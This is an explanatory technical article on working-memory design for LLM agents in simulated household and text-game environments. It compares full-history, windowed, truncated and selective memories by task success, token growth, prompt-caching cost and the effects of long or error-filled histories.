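# Selective versus full-history memory for LLM agents in simulated environments

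## What does an LLM agent remember while it acts?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task over several steps. At each step, the program passes the model an observation from the environment (text, an image or both), the model chooses an action, and the environment returns the result as the next observation. An episode is one attempt at one task, ending in success, failure or at the step limit. The agent's memory is whatever the program carries over from earlier steps and shows the model again. A full-history memory includes every earlier observation and action, while a selective memory includes only some observations, or only some of their content.

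Designers have to choose between full-history and selective memory because a full history grows with every step, while a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A selective memory stays short but may leave out information the agent needs later. Researchers mostly compare the two in simulated homes and text games, where they can run the same tasks with each type of memory and count how many the agent completes.

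### One task, step by step

"Put a clean apple in the fridge" is a typical task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The episode below is fictional but follows ALFWorld's rules and message templates.

At step 1, the model reads the task and an opening observation. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) quotes one that starts "You are in the middle of a room" and then lists the furniture. In a kitchen, the list might include six cabinets, a countertop, a sink basin and a fridge. It leaves out smaller objects, such as an apple, because the agent sees them only when it reaches and, if necessary, opens the place that holds them. Many studies also show the model the commands that the simulator will accept at that moment, about 30 on average according to *HeMeR* (2026). The model then picks a command, such as "go to cabinet 1".

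At step 2 the new observation is one line: the agent has arrived at cabinet 1, which is closed. A program that keeps the history sends the task and the opening observation again, followed by the first action and the new line. It has to repeat the earlier text because the model retains nothing from the previous call. The model's weights do not change during the episode, and *RLiD* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language agents, notes that such a model "sees only what the prompt contains".

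By step 10, the agent has taken six actions to reach and open cabinets 1, 2 and 3, which were all empty. It has then gone to the countertop, picked up an apple and walked to the sink. It has received ten observations, including the initial one. The latest describes the sink basin and its contents but not the apple in the agent's hand, because ALFWorld's arrival messages leave out what the agent is carrying. The agent should now clean the apple, and the evidence for this is in the previous observation, which confirmed the pickup.

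An agent without memory can still find out what it is holding in two ways. It can use a step on the "inventory" command, or it can check the list of accepted commands, which includes cleaning the apple only if the agent is holding it. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, a suite of text games for testing LLMs, treat that list as privileged information and leave it out. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 39% on a set of text games with the list in its prompt and 18% without it. A study that prints the list therefore gives every agent part of the current state without requiring a step, including the agents that are supposed to have no memory.

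### Working memory and the experience bank

Working memory is what an agent carries from step to step within one episode. An experience bank stores records of earlier episodes for the agent to consult in later ones. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HIAGENT*, call these "in-trial" and "cross-trial" memory, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, make a similar distinction between short-term and long-term memory.

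In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent adds an entry to its memory bank after an episode, recording the task, whether it succeeded, how many steps it took, and a compressed account of the actions. For the apple task, those actions are taking the apple, cleaning it in the sink, going to the fridge, and putting it in. The entry is useful the next time someone asks for a clean apple, perhaps in another kitchen, but it doesn't record which cabinets the agent has already opened in the current episode.

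A prompt can include both working memory and memories retrieved from a bank. The ALFWorld prompt in *ElasticMem* (2026) has one slot for retrieved memories and another for the history of the current episode. *MemHarness* (2026) shows the model its most recent observations and actions, and lets it search the bank before it acts. Research on both kinds of memory uses the word "selective", which causes some confusion, but the comparison between selective memory and full history is about working memory. Deleting an entry from working memory can remove a fact about the room the agent is in, whereas deleting one from a bank removes a hint about how such tasks usually go.

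### The test environments

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) translates ALFRED, a set of household tasks in a 3D simulator, into text games. The six kinds of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. Most of the burden on memory comes from searching, since the object may be in any of a dozen closed drawers and cabinets. A failed action returns only "Nothing happens".

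Studies usually measure the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. Shridhar and colleagues also report partial credit. For example, an agent told to "put a hot potato on the countertop" that delivers a cold potato has met one of three goal conditions. Step limits differ between studies. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) stops ALFWorld episodes at 100 steps. *MemPlan* (2026) reports an average of 127 steps for GPT-4o, so its limit must have been higher. A higher limit gives a wandering agent more chances to find the object it needs by luck, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

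*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), the engine underneath ALFWorld, generates text games. Researchers set the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest, so studies that test on TextWorld can use very different games. Cui and colleagues use ten cooking games that take 13.7 steps on average to solve. *BALROG* (2024) uses a treasure hunt, a cooking game and a coin-collecting game. The games in *Memorilla* (2026) have up to 65 rooms.

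The best models score at or near the maximum on the easier versions of ALFWorld and TextWorld. In Cui and colleagues' results, eight of the ten top-ranked models score 100 on the ALFWorld tasks, and eight of the ten do so on the TextWorld games. *MemPlan* also finds frontier models close to the maximum on ALFWorld and uses steps and tokens to measure the remaining differences. Better memory can therefore do little to raise the success rate on these tasks. Experiments on small models, or under tight limits, are more informative about memory, but their results are less certain to carry over to the strongest systems.

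Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EMBODIEDBENCH*, replace the text descriptions with pictures. Their benchmark has 1,128 tasks in four environments, two of which, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, involve household chores made up of high-level actions such as "find an apple". The agent gets an image from its own point of view and a line of text on whether its last action worked. In EB-Habitat it can navigate only to furniture and other receptacles, so it often has to visit several before it finds an object. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat each have six subsets of 50 tasks:

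- Base: plain instructions.
- Common Sense: indirect descriptions, such as "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days" for a refrigerator.
- Complex Instruction: a request inside a longer text, some of it irrelevant.
- Spatial Awareness: objects identified by their position relative to others.
- Visual Appearance: objects identified by colour or shape.
- Long Horizon: tasks that need many actions, typically more than 15 in EB-ALFRED.

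*MemCtrl* (Dorbala and Manocha, 2026) trains a small classifier to decide which observations to store. It reports results on five of the six subsets, leaving out Visual Appearance. One of its Complex examples tells the agent to move a bowl to the sofa if the fridge door is open, and a hammer otherwise. The agent has to check the fridge and still have the answer available several steps later. Each subset has 50 tasks, so one extra success raises the score by two percentage points, and small differences within a subset mean little.

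EmbodiedBench mainly gives an agent the current image and a text record of past actions and feedback, rather than all its earlier images, because the models of the time got confused about their present state when given several images. Removing images altogether did surprisingly little harm on EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of EB-ALFRED tasks with images and 58.0% without them. On EB-Habitat, it completed 59.0% with images and 56.0% without them. The text evidently contained much of what the agent needed.

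| Environment | Agent reads | Tasks | Step limit | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Text | 3,553 for training; for testing, 140 in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones | 50 in the original training; varies since | Success or failure, sometimes goal conditions |
| TextWorld | Text | No fixed number | 50 in *Memorilla*, 100 in Cui and colleagues | Usually the share of available points |
| EB-ALFRED | Image and text feedback | 300 | 30 | Success rate |
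| EB-Habitat | Image and text feedback | 300 | 30 | Success rate |

### Four baselines

Studies of agent memory usually compare a new method with one or more of four simple methods. At step 10 of the apple episode, each simple method gives the model the task plus the information listed below.

| Memory | What the model reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | The arrival at the sink | The apple in hand, the cabinets already searched |
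| Last few steps (here two) | The pickup and the arrival at the sink | The cabinets already searched |
| Full history | All ten observations and nine actions | Nothing |
| Truncated full history | The newest records that fit a token limit | The oldest records, beginning with the list of furniture |

Dorbala and Manocha write the case without memory as *a* = M(O_c, I), where the action *a* depends only on the current observation O_c and the instruction I. Hu and colleagues write the full history at step *t* as m_t = (o_t, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, …, a_0, o_0), where *o* stands for observations and *a* for actions. They call this the "STANDARD" strategy because most LLM agents used it.

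Agents kept a window of their last few steps before they were built on LLMs. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained for ALFWorld in 2020 kept the five most recent distinct observations, along with a learned running summary. It also permanently stored the first observation, because that one lists the furniture. Without this stored observation, the agent got worse at naming the right receptacles in unfamiliar rooms. Its memory was therefore already selective, using a rule its designers wrote by hand.

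Truncation means cutting the history to fit a limit, usually from the oldest end. *MemArbiter* (2026) calls its truncation baseline "Flat Recency", which keeps the newest records that fit into 500 or 750 tokens. A truncated history is identical to a full one until it reaches the limit, so the size of the limit is more informative than the label. *Memorilla* also limits its full-history baseline, to 4,096 tokens in evaluation, but its histories level off at about 3,200 tokens, so the limit rarely matters. Those histories already take up 800 tokens at the first turn, so a 500-token limit would have cut them before the agent had done anything.

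### When a shorter record is enough

In all these environments, the agent sees only part of the world at any moment. The standard mathematical description of this is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets it out in the form that most later work follows. The world is in some state *s*, such as the position of every object in the kitchen. An action *a* moves it to a new state *s′* with probability T(s, a, s′) and earns a reward R(s, a). The agent then gets an observation *o* with probability O(s′, a, o), but never sees the state itself.

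An agent that acts only on its latest observation must behave the same way in every place that looks the same, and Kaelbling and colleagues warn that such agents tend to get trapped in loops. Language models also get trapped in loops. *RLiD* trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on ALFWorld with a history of only two steps. In the failed episodes that the paper examined, the agent mostly circled among three or four receptacles until the 50 steps ran out. It repeated earlier states for 31 to 36 of those steps and left other cabinets unopened.

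A full history removes the cause of such loops, at least for an ideal reader, one that draws every correct inference from its prompt and acts on it. Such a reader can never do worse with the full history than with a shorter record made from it, because it could work out the shorter record itself and act on that.

It may not do any better, though. Kaelbling and colleagues replace the history with a belief state *b*, which gives each possible state of the world a probability b(s). After action *a* and observation *o*, the agent updates it:

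b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the chance that the action led to *s′*, the factor O weights that chance by how well *s′* fits the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Their example is a row of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east or west works 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. An agent that is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells has the belief (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). If it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450), and after a second such move (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). These four numbers contain all the information from the moves and observations about where the agent is, and the belief would still have only four numbers after a thousand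 moves. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and an agent that has it cannot raise its expected reward by using more data about the past.

In the kitchen, the note "cabinets 1 to 3 are empty, apple in hand" can replace the ten observations, provided the prompt repeats the task and shows where the agent is. Now that the agent has the apple, it no longer needs to remember the empty cabinets, unless the task calls for two apples.

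*RLiD* tested a note of roughly this kind. Alongside the two-step history, the program gave the model a list of which receptacles the agent had visited and which it had not. In a matched comparison on 134 unseen games, success at the end of training was 97.8% with the list and 91.8% without it, a difference of about eight games. This is good evidence that a short list can supply information missing from a short history, but weaker evidence about full histories, which the experiment did not include. The designers also knew in advance that ALFWorld mostly involves searching receptacles.

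An agent often doesn't know which observations will matter later. Côté and colleagues describe an agent that finds a locked blue chest and needs to know whether it has seen a blue key. If the key was six rooms back, an agent that decides what to keep as each observation arrives (write-time selection) had to judge the key's importance before it knew about the chest. An agent that stores everything and chooses what to show the model at each decision (read-time selection) can still look up the key. A true belief state would also include the key, but only because it covers every object in the game, so it gets long when the game is large. To keep a shorter record, the agent has to drop what won't affect future rewards, and it has to guess what that is.

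Unlike an ideal reader, an LLM may overlook the one useful line in a long prompt or act on an outdated one, so it can do worse with the full history than with a selective memory. Which works better depends on how far real models fall short of the ideal reader as the record grows, and on how often a selective memory drops something that the task later needs.

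## How fast does a full history grow, and what does it cost?

An agent with a full history rereads all its earlier observations at every step. Its prompt grows by about the same amount each time, so the total number of tokens it reads in an episode grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. However, model providers charge much less for text that the model has just read, which favours a memory that never changes what it has already stored.

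### Counting the tokens

Let *s* be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt (the instructions and the task), and *o* the number that each step adds (the new observation and the action before it). At step *t* a full-history prompt contains s + ot tokens. Over an episode of T steps, the model reads

sT + oT(T + 1)/2

tokens in all. The squared term comes from re-reading. The model reads the first observation T times, the second T − 1 times and the last one once, which averages (T + 1)/2 times each.

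A selective memory with retention rate *p* (the share of observations it keeps) still has to show the model the current observation at every step. Its prompt contains about s + o + po(t − 1) tokens, and the total is

(s + o)T + poT(T − 1)/2

This also grows with the square of T, because the memory still grows, but more slowly. The total grows in proportion to T only if the memory has a maximum size. With a window of the last *k* observations, the total is sT + o(kT − k(k − 1)/2) for any episode of at least *k* steps.

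The table gives the totals for s = 2,000 and o = 500.

| Memory | Tokens read in 50 steps | Tokens read in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (current observation only) | 125,000 | 250,000 |
| Last five observations | 220,000 | 445,000 |
| Selective, p = 0.4 | 370,000 | 1,240,000 |
| Full history | 737,500 | 2,725,000 |

A retention rate of 0.4 is realistic. Dorbala and Manocha used reinforcement learning to train a memory gate that kept about 39% of observations on EB-ALFRED and 28% on EB-Habitat.

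Five hundred tokens per step is high for a text game. *AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang et al., 2026) ran ALFWorld episodes of up to 50 steps, and the text histories peaked at about 3,000 tokens, or roughly 60 per step. With o = 60, the full history uses 176,500 tokens and the selective memory uses 132,400. Selection saves a quarter of the tokens instead of half, because the fixed prompt makes up most of the total.

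Coding agents are at the other extreme, since they read whole files. In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, Mason (2026) analysed 857 sessions between one heavy user and the coding agent Claude Code. The average call sent the model 82,061 tokens and got 88 back. In the median main session, the model processed each piece of tool output 84 times. The number of re-readings was about half the number of turns, which matches the average of (T + 1)/2 for a session of T turns.

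### When the history no longer fits

Images fill a context window much faster than ALFWorld's text does. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, images up to 392 pixels wide used about 458 tokens on average in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads both images and text. Five hundred tokens is therefore a reasonable allowance for one small camera frame and a line of feedback. Token count rises with image area, so doubling an image's width and height roughly quadruples the number of tokens.

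With a fixed prompt of 2,000 tokens, a window of 8,000 tokens holds 12 such frames and a window of 32,000 holds 60. Dorbala and Manocha point out that robots often collect more than one observation per second, which would fill the larger window in under a minute. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a million-token window for its Claude 4.6 and later models, enough for almost 2,000 frames, or about half an hour at one frame per second. The 30-step episodes of EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat need about 17,000 tokens at this image size. Whether they overflow the window depends on the model and the image resolution.

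When a history outgrows the window, the program has to end the episode or remove something. Ending the episode can produce a worse result, as *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows. In that study, an agent wrote and improved graphics-processor code for up to 200 steps, using a model with a window of 256,000 tokens. Without pruning, 98% of the runs in one set-up filled the window, after a median of 99 steps, and the resulting code ran 1.30 times as fast as the reference version. With pruning, the same model used the remaining steps and its code ran 2.23 times as fast as the reference. The task was much longer than any in ALFWorld, but a robot that sends a stream of images could reach the same limit.

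Truncation, the usual alternative, is also selection, but based only on age. Suppose the window holds 12 observations and the agent sees a mug on a shelf at step 3. The program deletes that observation at step 15. If the agent needs the mug at step 45, its memory goes back only to step 34, and the prompt may contain 12 observations of empty drawers and none of the shelf.

Mason tested an age rule on the coding agent. A program removed tool outputs that were more than four user turns old and longer than 500 bytes, and left a note on how to get them back. In a replay of 29 recorded sessions, the agent later requested only 354 of about 1.4 million removed items. This is weak evidence that the rule is harmless, because the replay could not show how an agent would behave once the text was gone, and many of the removed items were command outputs that no agent could have requested again. In an ordinary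 live session, the program removed four files, and the agent had to reopen one, a plan it had read at the start and needed throughout. In a live session of 681 turns, the program made 680 removals and the agent made 659 requests for removed material, partly because it was working with more files than the rule allowed it to keep.

A coding agent can recover a deleted file with one command, but an agent in a simulated kitchen has to know there was something to go back for and then use steps to walk back to the shelf.

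Dorbala and Manocha's "complete memory" baseline had a token limit to prevent overflow, so its history was truncated in any episode that reached the limit.

### Why re-reading can be cheap

Before a language model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values. With prompt caching, the provider stores these results for a short time. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses the results and charges less for that part. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of caching faults in agent software, explains that any change, insertion or reordering ends the match from that point onward.

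The rule is strict because a token's keys and values depend on its position and on the text before it. If a program deletes step 3 from a history, the text of step 4 stays the same but its stored keys and values are wrong. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes deleting entries from the stored keys and values without recomputing the rest. This requires control over the software that runs the model, so it is an option for people who host their own models.

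A full history only adds text at the end, so each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. The same is true of a memory gate that stores or discards each new observation and never edits what it has stored. Dorbala and Manocha's gate updates its store this way, but their formula also includes a retrieval function that selects stored records for the prompt. Each prompt would still begin with the previous one only if that function kept the earlier records unchanged and in order.

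In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed cached text at 0.1 times the normal input price for most Claude models, 0.05 times for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times for Fable 5.1. Storing new text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, and each reuse restarts the five minutes. The next table applies these prices to the 50-step example, giving each cost as the number of normal-price tokens that would cost the same. It assumes that the fixed prompt comes first and stays in the cache.

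| Memory | Tokens read | Cost at 0.1 | Cost at 0.05 | Cost at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 737,500 | 104,800 | 69,300 | 51,500 |
| Append-only gate, p = 0.4 | 370,000 | 68,100 | 50,900 | 42,300 |
| Last five observations | 220,000 | 128,400 | 123,300 | 120,700 |
| Contents chosen afresh at each step, p = 0.4 | 370,000 | 282,300 | 277,400 | 275,000 |

With a full history, only 27,000 of the episode's input tokens are new (2,000 for the fixed prompt and 500 for each step). The other 710,500 are repeats, and the caching discount applies to all of them. On Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens, the episode costs about $0.28 with caching and $2.95 without it.

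Selection therefore saves less money than the token counts suggest. The append-only gate halves the tokens but reduces the bill by only 27% at the Opus 5.5 price and 18% at the Fable 5.1 price. The window of five observations uses the fewest tokens of the four but costs more than the full history, because from step 6 onward every step removes the oldest observation and breaks the match. The last row is a worst case, since a program that picks its records again at each step may pick the same first few twice. These figures leave out the model's output, for which Anthropic charges five times the input price.

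The discount applies only to prompts above a minimum length. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimums as of January 2026 as 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4,096 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a prompt from a short text game may not qualify. Long prompts can also cost more per token. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token, cached or not, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. In the example, a full history would exceed that length just after step 196.

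### Caching in real agents

Lumer and colleagues measured the savings from caching on an agent that answered research questions by searching the web. They ran 40 sessions for each model and caching method, and compared each method with a baseline in which a random string at the start of the prompt prevented any cache match. Caching reduced costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. The saving for GPT-5.2 stayed at around 80% in separate tests with 3 to 50 searches per session.

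However, caching only the fixed instructions saved about as much as caching everything. For GPT-5.2, it cut costs by 81.4%, compared with 79.3% for caching everything. The instructions were 10,000 tokens long, and Lumer and colleagues explain that the rest of the conversation was small by comparison. An agent with long instructions and short observations can evidently rearrange its memory without adding much to its costs. The example above has short instructions and a long history, so rearranging its memory would add more.

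Nguyen and colleagues tested four ways of pruning the history on software-repair tasks with a memory limit of 16,000 tokens. Only the sliding window, which drops the oldest turns, cost more than keeping the full history. It cost 9% more with one model and 7% more with another. Their own method waits until the history reaches the limit, then prunes it in one step, dropping long tool outputs and keeping the most recent turns intact. It cost 21% and 23% less than the full history. The four methods' task completion rates were within 2.6 percentage points of each other.

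A short calculation shows why rare, large deletions are cheaper. Suppose a program deletes D tokens from the history, and K tokens of text that it wants to keep come after the deletion. Let *r* be the price of reading cached text and *w* the price of storing new text, both as multiples of the normal price. The provider has to process the K tokens again, at an extra cost of (w − r)K. Every step from then on is cheaper by rD. The deletion pays for itself after

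(w − r)K / (rD)

steps. If D and K are equal and w is 1.25, that takes 12 steps at a cached price of 0.1, 24 steps at 0.05 and 49 steps at 0.025. In EB-ALFRED, with its limit of 30 steps, a deletion of this kind would rarely save money at the two lower prices. It could still be worthwhile if the shorter prompt led to better decisions.

Programs often break the match by accident. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 fixed caching faults in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them produced no error message, so the agent kept working at a higher cost. In one case, the program deleted old images from the history after three turns, presumably to save tokens, which forced the provider to process the conversation again. In others, a clock time near the top of the prompt changed with every call. Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld prompt for text agents has a similar weakness. The number of steps taken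 appears before the history, so the match ends at that number even though the history only grows. Moving the count to the end of the prompt would fix this.

Caching makes old text cheaper to process, but as Mason notes, cached tokens still take up room in the context window, and the model still has to attend to them for every token it writes. The user Mason describes got 93.5% of all input tokens from the cache and still regularly ran out of context.

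### Keeping everything as a picture

AgentOCR, a method from Feng and colleagues, shrinks the history without leaving out any steps. It shows the model the text as an image in small print, because one image token can carry more text this way than one text token can.

The program keeps the history as text and draws each line as an image, with observations in blue and actions in red. It stacks these images into one picture and sends it to the model, along with the current observation and the accepted commands as text. ALFWorld's messages often repeat, so the program saves each line's image and reuses it, which cut the average drawing time per step from 3.5 seconds to 0.17 seconds. Feng and colleagues call the saved images an "optical cache", which is unrelated to prompt caching. It speeds up only the drawing, and the model still has to process the whole picture at each step.

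With each action, the model also chooses a compression factor *c* for the next picture. The program divides the picture's height and width by √c, which cuts the number of image tokens by about a factor of *c*. During training, the model received a small bonus of ln(c), but only in episodes where it completed the task. When Feng and colleagues applied the bonus in every round of training, the model raised the factor to 4.91, the text became hard to read, and success on ALFWorld fell to 45.3%. When they applied it in every fifth round, the factor settled at 1.28 and success was 78.2%.

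The table compares AgentOCR with text agents trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The token counts cover only the history, and the step limit was 50.

| Model size | History | ALFWorld success | Average tokens per step | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Text | 79.9% | 1,020 | 3,130 |
| 3 billion parameters | Picture | 78.2% | 380 | 1,140 |
| 7 billion parameters | Text | 81.8% | 950 | 2,810 |
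| 7 billion parameters | Picture | 81.2% | 430 | 1,220 |

Representing the history as a picture instead of text used 55% to 62% fewer tokens on average, and success fell by less than two percentage points. The two versions started from different base models, one for text only and one for text and images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the history's format. Training also mattered a lot. Before training, the larger model completed 31.3% of tasks with text and 25.3% with pictures.

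Like deleting observations, shrinking the picture too far loses information, but it affects every line at once. At a fixed factor of 1.2, the larger model kept 99.5% of the text agent's success on ALFWorld. At 2.0, it kept 87.2% on ALFWorld but only 66.8% on a set of question-answering tasks, where the history consisted of dense search results. ALFWorld's short, repetitive messages seem unusually easy to read at low resolution.

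AgentOCR reduces *o* by a factor of about 2.5, so the total still grows with the square of the number of steps, and the history still overflows the window, only later. It also works badly with prompt caching, because the picture comes at the start of the prompt and changes at every step, so a provider would have to process it again each time. For the smaller model, the picture uses about 380 normal-price tokens per step. The text history is almost three times as long, but if cached tokens are billed at 0.05 times the normal price and the prompt is long enough to qualify for caching, it would cost the same as about 120 normal-price tokens. The picture is the better choice when the window or the computer's memory is the constraint, as it often is for a small model running on a robot.

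## Does a long history hurt even when it fits?

A full history can fit in the context window and still make an agent perform worse, for three possible reasons. Length alone may weaken the model's reasoning, whatever the extra text contains. If so, deleting almost anything helps. Irrelevant content, such as descriptions of ten empty drawers, may distract the model, in which case the memory has to separate useful observations from useless ones. Or the model may copy its own recorded mistakes, and the memory could then drop failed actions and keep everything else. A memory gate could outperform a full history by doing any of these, so its success rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

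An early study, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), found that models use information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long prompt than near either end.

### Recorded mistakes in ALFWorld

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how much of an agent's history consists of failed actions and the error messages that follow them. They call this share the error token density:

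ETD = tokens in failed actions and their error messages / all tokens in the history

Failed actions include malformed commands and commands that the environment rejects. The small open model Qwen3-8B played each ALFWorld game four times, with a limit of 20 turns. It succeeded in 40.1% of episodes with no error text in the history and in 6.7% of episodes where error text filled at least 40% of the history. For episodes with amounts of error text between these two levels, success ranged from 11.7% to 16.7%.

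This correlation is weak evidence that errors in the history cause failure, because failed episodes would contain more errors even if the model never read them. Hard games produce more errors and more failures. Success also ends an episode, so an agent that finishes in eight turns has little time to make errors, while a stuck agent may repeat a rejected command until turn 20. Each rejected command also uses up a turn.

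To isolate the effect of reading them, Wang and colleagues stopped episodes a quarter of the way through or halfway, edited the history, and let the agent continue. The state of the environment and the number of remaining actions stayed the same, so the edit changed only what the model read. They compared each edited continuation with one from the original history, using three kinds of edit:

- Error insertion adds one, two or three turns in which the agent tries an invalid action and gets an error message.
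- Neutral insertion adds the same number of turns, with the same number of tokens, but without errors.
- Deletion removes the most recent failed turns from a history that contains some.

The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the two kinds of insertion. The last column is the difference between them.

| Insertion point | Turns inserted | Error turns | Neutral turns | Extra loss from errors |
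|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way in | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| A quarter of the way in | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| A quarter of the way in | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| Halfway | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Halfway | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

Inserting three error turns a quarter of the way in lowers performance by 8.2 points. Three neutral turns lower it by 5.6, so about two thirds of the loss comes from the added text rather than the errors. With a single error turn, the error content accounts for 3.8 of the 4.7 points lost. When a single error turn is inserted halfway through, the error content and the added text contribute about equally. The extra loss from errors shows no tendency to grow with the number of turns, so one recorded error seems to do about as much damage as three, apart from the effect of the added text. The loss from neutral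 turns grows with each one.

The neutral turns add both length and irrelevant content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Length is a doubtful explanation for a loss of almost six points, because three ALFWorld turns add little text. The neutral turns may do harm in another way, for example by leading the agent to imitate them and take more turns that achieve nothing.

Wang and colleagues repeated the quarter-way tests three times and got almost the same figures, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than ±0.9 points. But the repeats used the same games and stopping points, so the intervals are little help in predicting how the result would change with other games.

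Deleting one failed turn raised success by 2.5 points at the quarter mark and 2.0 points at the halfway mark. Deleting two raised it by 20.0 and 13.6 points. These gains mix two effects, because deleting failed turns removes errors and also shortens the history. Replacing the failed turns with neutral text of the same length would have separated these effects. The jump from 2.5 to 20.0 also doesn't measure the effect of the second deletion, because two failed turns can be deleted only from histories with at least two failures, and agents with such histories are more likely to be stuck and have more to gain.

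Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to train agents to make fewer errors. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times. The program scores each attempt on whether it succeeded and on what share of its commands the environment could execute, then compares both scores with those of the other attempts at the same task. The training signal is a weighted sum of the two comparisons:

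A = (1 − λ) · A_success + λ · A_valid

With λ set to 0.17 on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's success rate averaged 41.4% over three training runs, compared with 31.2% when training rewarded success alone. Error text fell from 8.6% of the history to 2.6%. The cleaner history may have helped, but an agent that wastes fewer turns on rejected commands would do better anyway.

### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of length separately from content. They put the information needed to solve a short problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. To check that the model could still find the information, they separately asked it to recite the problem word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000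 multiple-choice problems perfectly at the full length, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt.

Essays can distract the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then blocked the model from attending to the filler at all, so it could use only the original short problem, with the question further from the information. The next table gives the loss of accuracy in this last test, in percentage points.

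| Task | Llama, 3,750 tokens of filler | Llama, 30,000 | Mistral, 3,750 | Mistral, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 11.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 34.0 |
| School mathematics | 1.7 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 11.3 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| Writing code | 5.5 | 50.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

This is strong evidence that a long context can hurt performance even without distracting content, at least in small models. ALFWorld's text histories peak at about 3,000 tokens, close to the length of the shorter filler, where the loss was 2 to 11 points. EB-ALFRED's image histories would reach about 17,000 tokens. With 15,000 tokens of blocked filler, the two models lost 4 to 24 points, though image tokens probably don't behave exactly like blocked text.

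Du and colleagues relate the loss to earlier work that attributes such losses to how training exposes models to different positions in a text. Distance between the information and the question explains at most part of the loss, because Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17 when the information came right before the question and the blanks came before both.

They also tried having the model recite the relevant part of the long prompt, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt containing only that recitation. This amounts to read-time selection by the model. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, it raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the relevant part, which is easy when that part is one block at the start but harder when it is a line about a mug from 40 steps ago.

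### The model's own earlier words

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) edited models' earlier replies in conversations rather than in simulated environments. In each conversation, a simulated user revealed a task in pieces over several turns. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1.

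For 264 of the conversations, they also repeated the placeholder until it had as many words as the reply it replaced. The score rose by 0.068 with the long placeholder and 0.069 with the short one, so in these conversations the harm came from the content of the replies and hardly at all from their length. Wang and colleagues' three-turn insertions suggested the opposite. The difference may come from the task. In the placeholder test, a model that answers before it has all the information has to guess, and its wrong guesses stay in the conversation, even though the user's messages alone supply everything it needs.

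The small average gain combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Function-calling tasks gained 0.223, but coding tasks lost 0.133, plausibly because a final program builds on earlier drafts. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since models can give different answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to prevent this.

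Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the piecemeal format had lowered the score. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation raised the score, 10.8% lowered it and the rest made no difference. A reply's closeness to the end of the conversation had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the effect of replacing it. Truncation deletes replies by age, so it would be a poor way to remove the harmful ones.

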